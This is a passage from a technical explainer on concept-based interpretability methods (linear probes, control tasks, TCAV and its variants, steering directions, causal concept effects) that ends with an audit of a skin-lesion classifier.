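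Researchers still use control tasks, adapted to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained classifiers on embeddings from different positions in a language model's written reasoning to predict whether transferring an embedding into another run (patching) would succeed. Patching succeeded more often with embeddings from earlier positions, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore gave all embeddings at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among embeddings at the same position. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis had evidently picked up something besides position, since their AUC was higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

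### Comparing with an untrained network

To see what training contributes, researchers can repeat the analysis on a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang did this with part of ELMo. They kept its trained word embeddings but replaced the two layers above, which combine information from the whole sentence, with untrained ones. The table shows results for linear classifiers on parts of speech, except in the last column, which is for the harder task of finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. That task uses a bilinear classifier, the equivalent of a linear one for pairs of words.

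| Layer | Parts of speech | Selectivity | Grammatical links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 20.6 | 79.9% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 89.7% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 84.5% |

ELMo's second layer identified parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 96.3% for untrained layers. Most of the information needed for this task was already in the word embeddings. For grammatical links, ELMo's first layer scored nearly 10 points higher than the untrained layers, which is much stronger evidence that training made a difference.

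The second layer may have learned something about parts of speech despite the near-tie. Its higher selectivity suggests that the classifier relied less on recognising individual words and more on other properties of the embedding. Hewitt and Liang also cite Zhang and Bowman, who found a similar near-tie in 2018, but found that trained networks did significantly better than untrained ones when the classifiers had fewer training examples.

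*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes high selectivity as a sign that an embedding encodes a property. That may be right, but high selectivity does not show that training the layer produced the encoding, since the untrained layers had a selectivity of 20.6.

To compare projection plots from a trained and an untrained network, the analyst should use the same architecture, layer, examples and estimator in both, and estimate a new direction in the untrained network, ideally averaging over several sets of random weights. If the held-out AUC is 0.92 after training and 0.90 before, the plot is poor evidence that the network learned the concept. If it is 0.92 after and 0.60 before, training made the concept much easier to decode. If both AUCs are close to 1, the test is too easy to show a difference, and the analyst needs fewer examples or harder test inputs.

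### A concept at both ends of an axis

A flat ranking can be just as misleading. Suppose that half the inputs with a concept lie at −2 on some axis and half at 2, while all inputs without it lie at 0. Inputs with and without the concept both average 0, so the difference of means is zero. Ranking inputs along the axis puts half the concept inputs first and half last. The AUC is therefore 0.5, the same as chance, even though distance from 0 identifies the concept perfectly.

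A sample will rarely be balanced. If 26 of 50 concept examples lie at 2, their mean is 0.08 and the estimated direction points to the right. Another sample might make it point to the left, but the AUC is 0.5 either way.

Accuracy can still be well above chance. With equal numbers in the two groups, a linear classifier that accepts everything above 1 correctly classifies all the inputs without the concept and half of those with it, or 75% overall. A classifier that is clearly better than chance but has an AUC near 0.5 is therefore a warning sign. A plot would also show the concept to be common in the bins at both ends and absent in the middle.

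One remedy is to divide the concept set into clusters and estimate a direction for each. Subtracting the comparison mean from each cluster mean gives the directions 2 and −2. An input at x scores 2x along the first and −2x along the second. The higher score is 4 for every input with the concept and 0 for every input without it.

### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar give a more realistic example. A network that distinguishes tigers, lions, cows and zebras has to separate those four classes, but nothing in its training requires it to separate striped animals from plain ones. Suppose it places the classes at the corners of a square:

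| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Cow | Tiger |
| Bottom | Zebra | Lion |

A straight line can separate any one corner from the other three, but it can't separate the tigers and zebras from the lions and cows. In a layer with more dimensions, a flat boundary can separate these two pairs of class averages if the four averages don't all lie in one plane.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which may consist of several separate parts. They start by measuring how similar an embedding h is to each example e, using a function such as

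k(h, e) = exp(−γ²‖h − e‖²),

where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The "concept density" at h is its average similarity to the concept set minus its average similarity to the comparison set. In the example with concept inputs at −2 and 2, setting γ = 1 gives a density of about 0.48 at both of those points and −0.98 at 0. To draw the region's boundary, they train an SVM that uses the same similarity function, which lets the boundary curve.

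They compared this method with linear classifiers on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of birds. For each concept, they used 200 examples with it and 200 without it, and tested the classifiers on separate data. The regions were substantially more accurate, especially in the later layers. The advantage was small in one network, a ResNet-50 trained on the birds, where regions averaged 89% accuracy and linear classifiers averaged 87%.

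Part of the large advantage on digits may come from the network's shape. The layer before its output has only five numbers, and in five dimensions a flat boundary can divide ten points into two groups in only about three quarters of the possible ways, while a curved boundary can do so in all of them.

That flexibility also makes the digit results harder to interpret. Crabbé and van der Schaar assigned each concept, such as "contains a loop", to whole digit classes. If a network put each digit in its own cluster, a curved boundary could separate any set of digits from the rest, whether or not they had anything in common. A control task with random sets of digits would show whether the "loop" digits are easier to separate than arbitrary ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar's permutation test shows only whether the classifiers do better than they would with shuffled labels.

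The TCAR score is the share of a class's inputs that fall inside the concept's region. Its correlation with the true share of inputs showing the concept was 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV scores. This comparison favours TCAR scores because they estimate how common a concept is in a class, whereas TCAV scores measure how the output responds to the concept.

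### Concept boundary vectors

Walker also uses the shape of the boundary between concepts, but summarises it in a single direction. The method takes pairs of neighbouring embeddings on opposite sides of the boundary, rescales the difference between each pair to length 1, and fits a vector whose cosine with these differences is as high as possible.

Walker compared these vectors with CAVs in a small network trained on handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept. Moving an embedding along the boundary vector from one digit to another almost always raised the output for the second digit more than moving it along the CAV did. The boundary vectors also did better at "concept algebra", in which the vector from 1 to 2 plus the vector from 2 to 3 should resemble the vector from 1 to 3. This second result is weak evidence that they capture concepts better, since the difference of means passes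 the test automatically:

(m₂ − m₁) + (m₃ − m₂) = m₃ − m₁.

The method assumes that one direction can represent most of what distinguishes two concepts. When the concept lies at −2 and 2, the differences across the boundary point in opposite directions and cancel, so boundary vectors fail in the same way as the difference of means.

### Days of the week in a circle

Some concepts need two dimensions because their values form a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched language models for irreducible features. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two parts that vary independently or never occur together. They grouped similar features from sparse autoencoders and examined the embeddings that each group could reconstruct. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the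 months of the year each formed a circle in calendar order.

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Their dot products with the direction towards Monday are:

| Day | Dot product |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday, Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday, Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday, Friday | −0.90 |

When the days of the week lie on a circle, one direction can pick out Monday and another can pick out the weekend. But no direction in the circle's plane can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, or rank the whole week from Monday to Sunday. Whether the ranking looks clear or flat therefore depends on which grouping or order the analyst tests for.

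The circle can affect a model's answers. When Engels and colleagues changed a day's position on it, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B changed their answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 such questions correctly, about the number expected from guessing.

Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday, which could mean that the circle encodes the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this with clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. Later hours did shift embeddings towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The main axis for clock time was almost perpendicular to the circle, and moving embeddings around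 the circle barely changed the hour that the model predicted. Ranking times by their position on the circle would therefore produce a sensible order, even though the embedding encodes clock time mainly elsewhere.

Gupta and colleagues also found that surrounding text can hide a clear pattern. They took thousands of short web excerpts ending in a weekday. Embeddings of the same day were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To see why, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, and found that the preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together. When they subtracted each excerpt's seven-day average from its embeddings, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and the days formed separate clusters. A ranking of mixed texts may therefore look flat until the analyst centres the embeddings separately for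 each context.

### Why single directions remain useful

Despite these exceptions, a single direction is a good place to start because it gives one axis to plot and can work with fewer examples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* notes that a typical concept in Broden has about 50 example pictures. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's tests on digits, the accuracy of concept regions levelled off only at about 200 examples per set.

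A flexible classifier is also more likely to learn the concept from its own training examples. With enough of them, it can recover anything that the earlier layers have not discarded. It could learn to recognise dogs from raw pixels, but that would not show that the pixels represent "dog" in any useful sense. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a classifier with 1,000 hidden units identified parts of speech with 97.1% accuracy from untrained layers and 97.0% from ELMo's second layer, so its accuracy alone did not show that training the layers had made a difference.

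Linear methods miss some information. Hewitt and Liang's most accurate classifier for predicting grammatical links was nonlinear, even after they adjusted the classifiers to improve selectivity. Its accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear one.

When a ranking is flat, the analyst should first check whether the direction is mostly noise from too few examples. The next steps are to look for several clusters in the concept set and to try other layers. A nonlinear classifier is worth trying after that, along with a control task and an untrained network. The table shows what each result supports, assuming that the analyst used held-out inputs and enough examples:

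| Ranking | Network | Decoder | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Trained | Linear | The concept is linearly decodable, though not necessarily because of training. |
| Clear | Untrained | Linear | The concept is decodable without training. |
| Flat | Trained | Linear | This direction does not rank inputs by the concept, but the layer may still encode it. |
| Flat | Untrained | Linear | If the trained network's ranking is clear, training made the concept easier to decode linearly. |
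| Clear | Trained | Nonlinear | The embedding contains information about the concept, but the decoder may have done much of the work. |
| Clear | Untrained | Nonlinear | Enough information survives random layers for a flexible decoder to find the concept. |
| Flat | Trained | Nonlinear | The information may be missing, or this decoder may be unable to extract it. |
| Flat | Untrained | Nonlinear | If the same decoder succeeds on the trained network, training made the concept easier to extract. |

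## Whether the network uses the direction for its output

A network's output can rise along a concept direction in a projection plot even if the network doesn't use that direction. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. The concept direction is (1, 0), and the network's output is the second coordinate. The projection value is then the first coordinate, so it has a correlation of 0.8 with the output. Inputs with a projection value of 2 have an average output of 1.6, and those at −2 average −1.6, so a plot shows a clear upward trend. But moving an embedding along the direction, say from (2, 1.6) to (3, 1.6), leaves the output at 1.6.

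A network can also use a direction when the plot of its output against the projection value is flat. If the output is the second coordinate minus 0.8 times the first, its covariance with the projection value is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the plot is flat. Moving an embedding one unit along the direction still lowers the output by 0.8. To find out whether a network uses a direction, an analyst has to change the embedding or the input and see what happens to the output.

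### Sensitivity

The smallest possible change gives a derivative. Write h for the embedding φ(x) and v for a concept direction of length 1. For a small step ε, the output of the remaining layers is approximately

g(h + εv) ≈ g(h) + ε ∇g(h) · v,

where the gradient ∇g(h) lists how fast the output changes with each coordinate. Subtracting g(h), dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the sensitivity,

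S(x) = ∇g(h) · v.

For example, let the output be the product of two coordinates, z₁z₂. Its gradient is (z₂, z₁). Along v = (0.6, 0.8), four inputs have these sensitivities:

| Embedding | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (3, 2) | 3.4 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| (−1, 2) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| (2, −3) | (−3, 2) | −0.2 |

For a classifier, Kim and colleagues define g as the score for one class before the network converts the scores into probabilities. A positive sensitivity therefore doesn't guarantee that the class becomes more likely. If moving along the "striped" direction raises the score for "zebra" by 1 and the score for "tiger" by 2, the sensitivity for "zebra" is positive, but "zebra" becomes less likely relative to "tiger".

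*Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* uses sensitivity to check whether the scores from two automatic graders of spoken English depend on traits that should not affect them. It measures the cosine between each concept direction and the gradient of the predicted score, averaged over speakers. One grader, based on the speech model Whisper, processes both the recording and its transcript. In one of its layers, a linear classifier identified the speaker's gender with 85% accuracy, but the cosine between the gender direction and the gradient was only −0.02. The cosine was 0.17 for proficiency at or above A2, a basic level, which should affect the score.

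Some of the 85% accuracy may be overfitting, because it was measured on the speakers used to train the classifier, and the layer has more coordinates (2,048) than there were speakers with a known gender (1,256). The low sensitivity is easier to interpret, because a random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given gradient.

The other grader uses only transcripts. In its 20-dimensional last hidden layer, the cosine for speakers whose first language is Dutch was 0.48, about twice what a random direction would typically give. This isn't clear evidence of bias, because human examiners also scored Dutch speakers higher, by 0.82 points on average on a scale from 0 to 6.

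### From sensitivities to a TCAV score

The formula for the TCAV score counts the inputs with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class).

A class made up of the four inputs in the table would score 0.75. A score near 1 means that moving along the direction raises the output for almost every input in the class, and a score near 0 means that it does so for almost none.

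The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. If 90 images have a sensitivity of 0.01 and 10 have a sensitivity of −10, the score is 0.9 although the average sensitivity is about −1. An analyst should report the average, or preferably the whole distribution, alongside the score.

This matters most in the last layers. If the remaining computation is linear, g(h) = w · h + b, the gradient is w for every input, so the sensitivity is always w · v. The TCAV score can then only be 0 or 1, and a negligible effect can score the same as a large one. Averaging over several concept directions can produce values in between, but an average of 0.8 means that 80% of the directions had a positive sensitivity, not that the concept helps 80% of the images.

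To check that a score isn't an accident of the comparison set, Kim and colleagues apply a two-sided t-test to the scores from their 500 or so retrained CAVs:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs).

They halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. With 500 runs, the test can detect very small departures from 0.5. For example, if the scores average 0.54 with a standard deviation of 0.3, then t ≈ 3.0 and p ≈ 0.003, even though 0.54 is close to neutral. *Explaining Explainability* compares the scores with those of CAVs trained on random pictures instead of with a fixed 0.5.

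Neither test protects against tampering. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) showed that subtly altering the concept pictures can make a concept that is important to a network look unimportant, or the reverse.

### Scores that stay unstable

Adding examples makes the concept direction more stable, but *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* found that the variance of the TCAV scores often fell at first and then levelled off. It attributes the levelling off to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the direction reverses its sign.

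*α-TCAV* models this for a single input. Suppose the true sensitivity is μ, and estimating the direction from N examples gives a normally distributed estimate with mean μ and variance σ²/N. The estimate is positive with probability Φ(√N μ/σ):

| True sensitivity | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.02σ | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| 0.2σ | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Enough examples will eventually determine the sign of any nonzero sensitivity, though a weak one may take far more examples than the analyst has. If the sensitivity is exactly zero, the measured sign remains equally likely to be positive or negative. If the remaining layers are linear, the sensitivity changes sign for every input at once, so the score jumps between 0 and 1.

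*α-TCAV* replaces this all-or-nothing count with a smooth function. Each input contributes Φ(αS) instead of 0 or 1, so a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half. A very large α gives back the ordinary TCAV score, and a very small one gives 0.5 for everything. In practice, the method divides each sensitivity by τ, its standard deviation across different samples of examples, and averages

Φ(κS/τ)

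over the class. With κ = 1, each term estimates the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the result has the same expected value as an average of TCAV scores from s separate directions, each estimated from 1/s of the examples.

Suppose two inputs have sensitivities of 0.3 and −0.1, and τ is 0.2 for both. The ordinary score is 0.5. With κ = 1, the terms are Φ(1.5) ≈ 0.93 and Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31, so the smoothed score is 0.62. It is higher because the evidence that the first sensitivity is positive is stronger than the evidence that the second is negative.

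Smoothing reduces the instability at zero but doesn't remove it. The formulas in *α-TCAV* give these variances for an input with no true sensitivity:

| Score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Ordinary TCAV, one direction | 0.25 |
| Average over five directions | 0.05 |
| Smoothed, κ = 1 | 0.083 |
| Smoothed, κ = 1/2 (matches five directions) | 0.032 |

None of these falls as N grows, because τ shrinks along with the sensitivity and the spread of their ratio stays the same. With a fixed α, the score would settle at 0.5, but the analyst would have to decide in advance how small a sensitivity must be to count as negligible.

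The researchers tested the method on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten species. They estimated each direction 250 times from 40, 160 or 400 examples. The smoothed score with κ = 1/2 had the lowest variance and stayed close to the average over five directions, while the ordinary score varied most. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing mainly affects how certain a score looks.

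The choice of examples had a larger effect. Some attributes are more common in some species, so the researchers compared directions estimated from all the birds at once with directions that averaged the contrasts within each species. The share of images with a positive sensitivity often differed considerably between the two. *α-TCAV* notes that smoothing cannot correct a direction that partly measures species.

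Given a fixed supply of examples, *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* recommends dividing them among several directions and averaging the scores, whereas *α-TCAV* recommends estimating one direction from all of them. Averaging stabilises the ordinary score but also biases it towards neutral. Suppose one direction from all the examples would give a positive sensitivity 98% of the time. Directions that each use a twenty-fifth of the examples would do so only 66% of the time, so their average score would be a stable but misleadingly weak 0.66. The smoothed score can reproduce this average from one direction with less variance, and with κ = 1 it is less biased towards neutral. The single direction is therefore the better choice if the analyst can estimate τ.

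### Different layers, different answers

An analyst who computes TCAV scores in two layers may get contradictory results. *Explaining Explainability* asks when directions v₁ in an earlier layer and v₂ in a later one have the same effect. If T stands for the layers between them, the condition is

T(h + v₁) = T(h) + v₂ for every embedding h.

The researchers prove that, if T is smooth, this requires

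T(h) = p(h) + Mh + b,

where M is a matrix, b is a constant vector, and p repeats itself whenever h moves by v₁. The step v₁ then leaves p unchanged and adds Mv₁, so v₂ = Mv₁. A trained network is unlikely to repeat itself at exactly the spacing of a concept direction, which in practice leaves only a linear T.

The condition can fail with a ReLU. Moving the ReLU's input from 2 to 3 raises its output by 1, but moving it from −3 to −2 leaves the output at 0, so no single v₂ matches both steps. The condition can still hold across inputs that activate the same units, because the layers act linearly on those inputs.

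For very small steps, the direction in the later layer that matches v₁ depends on the input. If J is the matrix of derivatives of T at h, a step along v₁ moves the later embedding along Jv₁, and both changes have the same effect on the output. Analysts estimate v₂ from the examples instead of computing it from v₁, so the two layers' scores measure responses to different changes.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the directions for "striped" in neighbouring layers matched better than random directions but far from perfectly. They still did not match perfectly when the researchers adjusted the later direction to match as well as possible.

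They also measured how often scores in different layers fell on the same side of neutral. Their consistency score is

|2(share of layers above neutral − 0.5)|,

which is 1 if all the layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for the Elements images and 0.868 for six classes and 16 concepts in the ResNet-50. These averages sound reassuring, but a score of 0.5 already means that a quarter of the layers disagree with the rest. In Elements, 23% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, and in the ResNet-50, 14% were.

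In Elements, "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative one in the next, although linear classifiers detected shapes with over 93% accuracy in every layer. In the ResNet-50, "striped" appeared to have a positive influence on both "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but not in earlier ones. Leopards have spots, so the direction in that late layer may respond to patterned fur in general. The researchers recommend testing several layers. This helps only if the analyst reports all of them, rather than just the one with the clearest result.

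### Adding and removing a direction

Derivatives describe tiny changes, whereas gaining or losing a concept usually moves an embedding a long way. An analyst can test a larger change by adding γv to the embedding and running the remaining layers again:

change in output = g(h + γv) − g(h).

A large change in z can move the output in the opposite direction from the one the derivative predicts, or move it when the derivative is zero. If the output is z − z², the derivative at z = 0 is 1, but moving z to 2 lowers the output from 0 to −2. If the output is ReLU(z − 3), the derivative at z = 1 is 0, but moving z to 5 raises the output from 0 to 2.

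To remove a direction instead, the analyst can reset the embedding's component along v to its average value:

h − ((h − c) · v)v,

where c is the centre of mass. If the output changes, the network was using something along that direction. If it doesn't, the network may have a backup. Suppose the output is the larger of two coordinates and both equal 2. Resetting the first to 0 leaves the output at 2, although the network would have depended on it if the second had been lower.

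Large changes can also produce embeddings that no real input would have. In the earlier example of two coordinates with a correlation of 0.8, suppose both now have a mean of 0. Adding two units along (1, 0) moves an average embedding to (2, 0). Only about 0.4% of real embeddings are at least this unusual, because a high first coordinate normally comes with a high second one. The network's behaviour there may reveal little about how it treats ordinary inputs.

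The point (2, 1.6) is much more typical, since about 14% of embeddings are at least as unusual. But to reach it, the analyst must also raise the second coordinate. If that coordinate measures another concept, either concept could have caused a change in the output. Small steps make the resulting embeddings less unusual, and *Explaining Explainability* scales its steps to the average length of the layer's embeddings for this reason, but small steps don't separate the effects of the two concepts.

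### Directions that detect and directions that change behaviour

Steering means adding a direction to change a model's behaviour. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, argues that researchers need evidence from steering before concluding that a model uses a direction.

The direction that detects a concept best is usually not the one that changes behaviour most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between a classifier and the difference of means:

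v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₁ − m₀),

where Σ is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula approaches Fisher's discriminant. When λ is large, Σ hardly matters and the result approaches the difference of means. In the earlier two-dimensional example of Fisher's discriminant, the direction goes from (1, −0.8) at λ = 0 to (1, −0.4) at λ = 1 and about (1, −0.07) at λ = 10.

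They tested three language models on truthfulness and sentiment. A stronger push changes more than the target concept, so they compared all the directions at strengths that changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. Detection worked best when λ was about equal to the average variance per coordinate, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times that variance. They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and in 59 of 60 cases the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference of means as the best direction for detection.

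How much the choice of direction mattered depended on the concept. The best detector had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means for truthfulness, but about the same effect for sentiment. An intermediate direction steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to estimate the directions matched those used for steering.

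The difference of means ranked held-out texts with an AUC of only 0.60 to 0.89. A direction that gives a clear projection plot can therefore have much less effect on a model's behaviour than one whose plot looks unimpressive.

The effect of a direction also depends on the text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured a concept by the total probability that a language model gives to words associated with it. They showed that, for a small step along v, the change in this probability is a product of three factors:

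- capacity, which is how much the step changes the model's scores for possible next words
- responsiveness, which is √(P(1 − P)) if the concept's words have a total probability of P
- alignment, which is the correlation between the changes in the scores and whether each word belongs to the concept.

Suppose a step raises the score of the concept's only word by a small amount δ and leaves the other words' scores unchanged. If the word has a probability of 0.1, capacity is 0.3δ, responsiveness is 0.3 and alignment is 1, so the probability rises by about 0.09δ. If the word has a probability of 0.001, the same step raises the probability by only about 0.001δ.

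Shafran and Geva added difference-of-means directions for 50 concepts to four language models. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, compared with cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were all high. When alignment was low, adding a concept's direction could make the concept's words less likely. Some reduction was inevitable because the formula multiplies the three factors, but the experiment confirms that the formula remains useful for steps of realistic size.

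In one example, the model had to continue the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". The researchers used the formula to calculate that adding the direction for "green" at the word "green" would raise the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as adding it at the final word. The final position had more capacity, but its alignment was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

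On average, the models' outputs depended mainly on about 23 to 47 directions per context (around 1% of the available dimensions), which varied by context. Shafran and Geva used this finding to train "causal probes", classifiers restricted to the directions that matter most across a concept's example texts. Accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but a combined score for steering and fluency improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model.

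Some information may be readable from a model's activations even if the model can't act on it. For example, the activations can indicate that an answer is likely to be wrong without containing the right one. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a direction that represents whether an answer will be correct, and none consistently raised the success rate on held-out questions. The tests were small (one used only 12 tasks), so they could have missed a modest benefit.

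Sadeghi and Becker found a similar pattern with factual questions. Steering towards "unknown" made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often on questions where their wrong answers varied between attempts, compared with 2 to 5 points where they mostly repeated the same wrong answer. Steering rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one, and steering in a random direction did so about as often.

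### Confounding

Changing the input avoids the problem of unnatural embeddings and tests the concept itself. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a concept's effect as

CaCE = E[output | do(concept present)] − E[output | do(concept absent)].

"Do" means that someone adds or removes the concept and leaves everything else unchanged. In one example, cars and bicycles often appear together in a dataset. If a network recognises bicycles equally well after someone edits out the cars, the effect of "car" on its output for "bicycle" is zero, despite the correlation.

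To test this, Goyal and colleagues generated images of a single red or green bar, which the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. They could recolour each bar and compare the outputs, so they knew the true effect of colour:

| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect | Difference in average output | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
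| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fourth column compares the average output for red bars with the average for green bars, without recolouring anything. A projection plot makes the same kind of comparison. In the first row, 60% of red bars and 40% of green bars are horizontal, so a perfect classifier that ignored colour would still produce a difference of 0.2.

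The TCAV scores are on a different scale from the true effects, so the two needn't match, but a score should be near 0.5 when colour has no effect. The first score is 0.76. In another version, where 90% of horizontal bars and 10% of vertical bars were red, the network still ignored colour, but the TCAV score was 1.0. A likely reason is that the "red" direction also measured orientation, just as the "red" direction in Elements also measured triangles.

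Editing photographs is harder than recolouring bars, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generator to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. For the bars, one version of this method estimated the effects in the four rows as 0.02, 0.44, 0.49 and 0.59, close to the true values. A version that started from real images was much less accurate when the effect was large, estimating 0.30 in the last row, where the true effect was 0.58. The generator can also learn the confounding, for example by adding cars whenever it adds bicycles.

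They suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect on the output and that changing a random label unrelated to the image has almost none. On coloured digits, the estimated effect of the random label was 0.003. Failing either check shows that something is wrong, but passing both doesn't prove that the generator changes only the intended concept.

CaCE can show that a network responds to a concept without showing that the response depends on the analyst's direction. Pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept make it possible to test this too. If their embeddings are h without the concept and h′ with it, the analyst can transfer only the part of the difference that lies along v:

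share of the effect = [g(h + ((h′ − h) · v)v) − g(h)] / [g(h′) − g(h)].

Suppose an input's embedding is h = (0, 0) without the concept and h′ = (2, 1) with it, and the concept direction is v = (1, 0). If the output is z₁ + 2z₂, adding the concept raises it from 0 to 4. Adding only the part of h′ − h along v to h gives (2, 0) and an output of 2, so the direction accounts for half the effect. If the output is z₂ alone, as in this section's first example, the share is 0, even though the direction ranks inputs with the concept above those without it. The altered embedding can be unlike those the network normally produces, so a share measured on many pairs is more convincing if the remaining layers also behave normally on other outputs.

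## A skin-lesion classifier checked from start to finish

*Explaining Explainability* applies its checks to a network that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin lesions. The TCAV scores looked convincing, but the paper deliberately leaves most of them uninterpreted. Nicolson's doctoral thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging* (2024), describes the same experiment in more detail.

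### The study that prompted the audit

Photographs of skin lesions often contain confounders, such as rulers, hairs and the dark corners left by a circular aperture, which accompany a diagnosis in the data but are not signs of disease. *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Bissoto and colleagues in which a network reached an AUC of 0.73 on images whose lesions were completely covered.

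Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on skin images and grouped heatmaps of the areas it relied on. The network often linked dark corners to melanoma and rulers to benign lesions. They then estimated directions for clinical concepts and confounders, and replaced the network's final layers with a classifier that receives only the projections onto those directions. A user can tell this classifier to ignore a concept. In one test, every melanoma in the training images had dark corners, but the test images did not follow this pattern. The ordinary network recognised 23% of the test melanomas, and the corrected classifier recognised 85%.

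A correction like this relies on each direction measuring what its label says, which is what Nicolson's team set out to check.

### Network, concepts and examples

Yan and colleagues' dataset was not public, so the team fine-tuned its own ResNet-50 on ISIC 2019, a public collection of skin-lesion images. The network's AUC for melanoma was 0.91 on validation images.

The concept examples came from derm7pt, Simon Fraser University's *7-point criteria evaluation Database*, which contains over 2,000 images labelled using a checklist for assessing lesions. Yan and colleagues had taken twelve clinical concepts from it, ten of which form opposed pairs, such as regular and irregular streaks. Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* that irregular streaks, dots and pigment networks can indicate melanoma, while the regular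 forms usually indicate a benign lesion. Images that show neither form are labelled "absent".

The team labelled three confounders by hand: rulers, dark corners and dark borders (black rectangles at the edge). They used 70 images per concept and 30 random comparison sets, which gave 30 directions per concept in each layer.

### Accuracy against two comparison sets

The first check was whether the directions could detect their concepts in separate test images:

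| Concepts | Comparison images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Random | 50–65% |
| Clinical | Labelled "absent" | 60–75% |
| Confounders | Random | 80–90% |

Nicolson suggests that random images worked badly as comparison images because the clinical concepts are common, so many of the random images show them too. Lucieri and colleagues' counts support this for some concepts. Of the 823 derm7pt images they used, 47% had irregular dots and globules. Suppose a direction classifies 70% of images correctly, both among those with this concept and among those without it. If 47% of the comparison images show the concept, the measured accuracy falls to about 61%. But only 12% of the images had regular streaks, and the same calculation for that concept gives 68%. The presence of a concept in the comparison images may therefore not explain the low accuracy for every concept.

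A classifier can tell irregular streaks from no streaks by detecting streaks of any kind, so the improvement with "absent" images doesn't necessarily mean that the directions were better.

The team thinks the confounders were easier to detect because they are visually simple. Yan and colleagues had found a similar gap, with accuracies of 62.5% to 77.5% for clinical concepts and 100% for confounders.

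### Scores that looked right

The team next computed TCAV scores, which here are the share of images whose melanoma output rises when their activations move along a concept's direction. They counted a concept's scores as significant if the scores differed from those of CAVs trained on random images at p < 0.01.

The irregular concepts had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Many clinical concepts had similar scores across several layers and with both kinds of comparison image. The scores for confounders, such as rulers and dark corners, were often not significant. Someone who saw only these scores would have concluded that the network judges lesions much as a dermatologist does and shows little sign of relying on confounders.

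Lucieri and colleagues had drawn a similar conclusion about another skin-lesion network, writing that their TCAV scores suggested it "makes use of disease-related concepts in the correct way". They had tested one layer, and *Explaining Explainability* lists their study among those that would have benefited from its checks.

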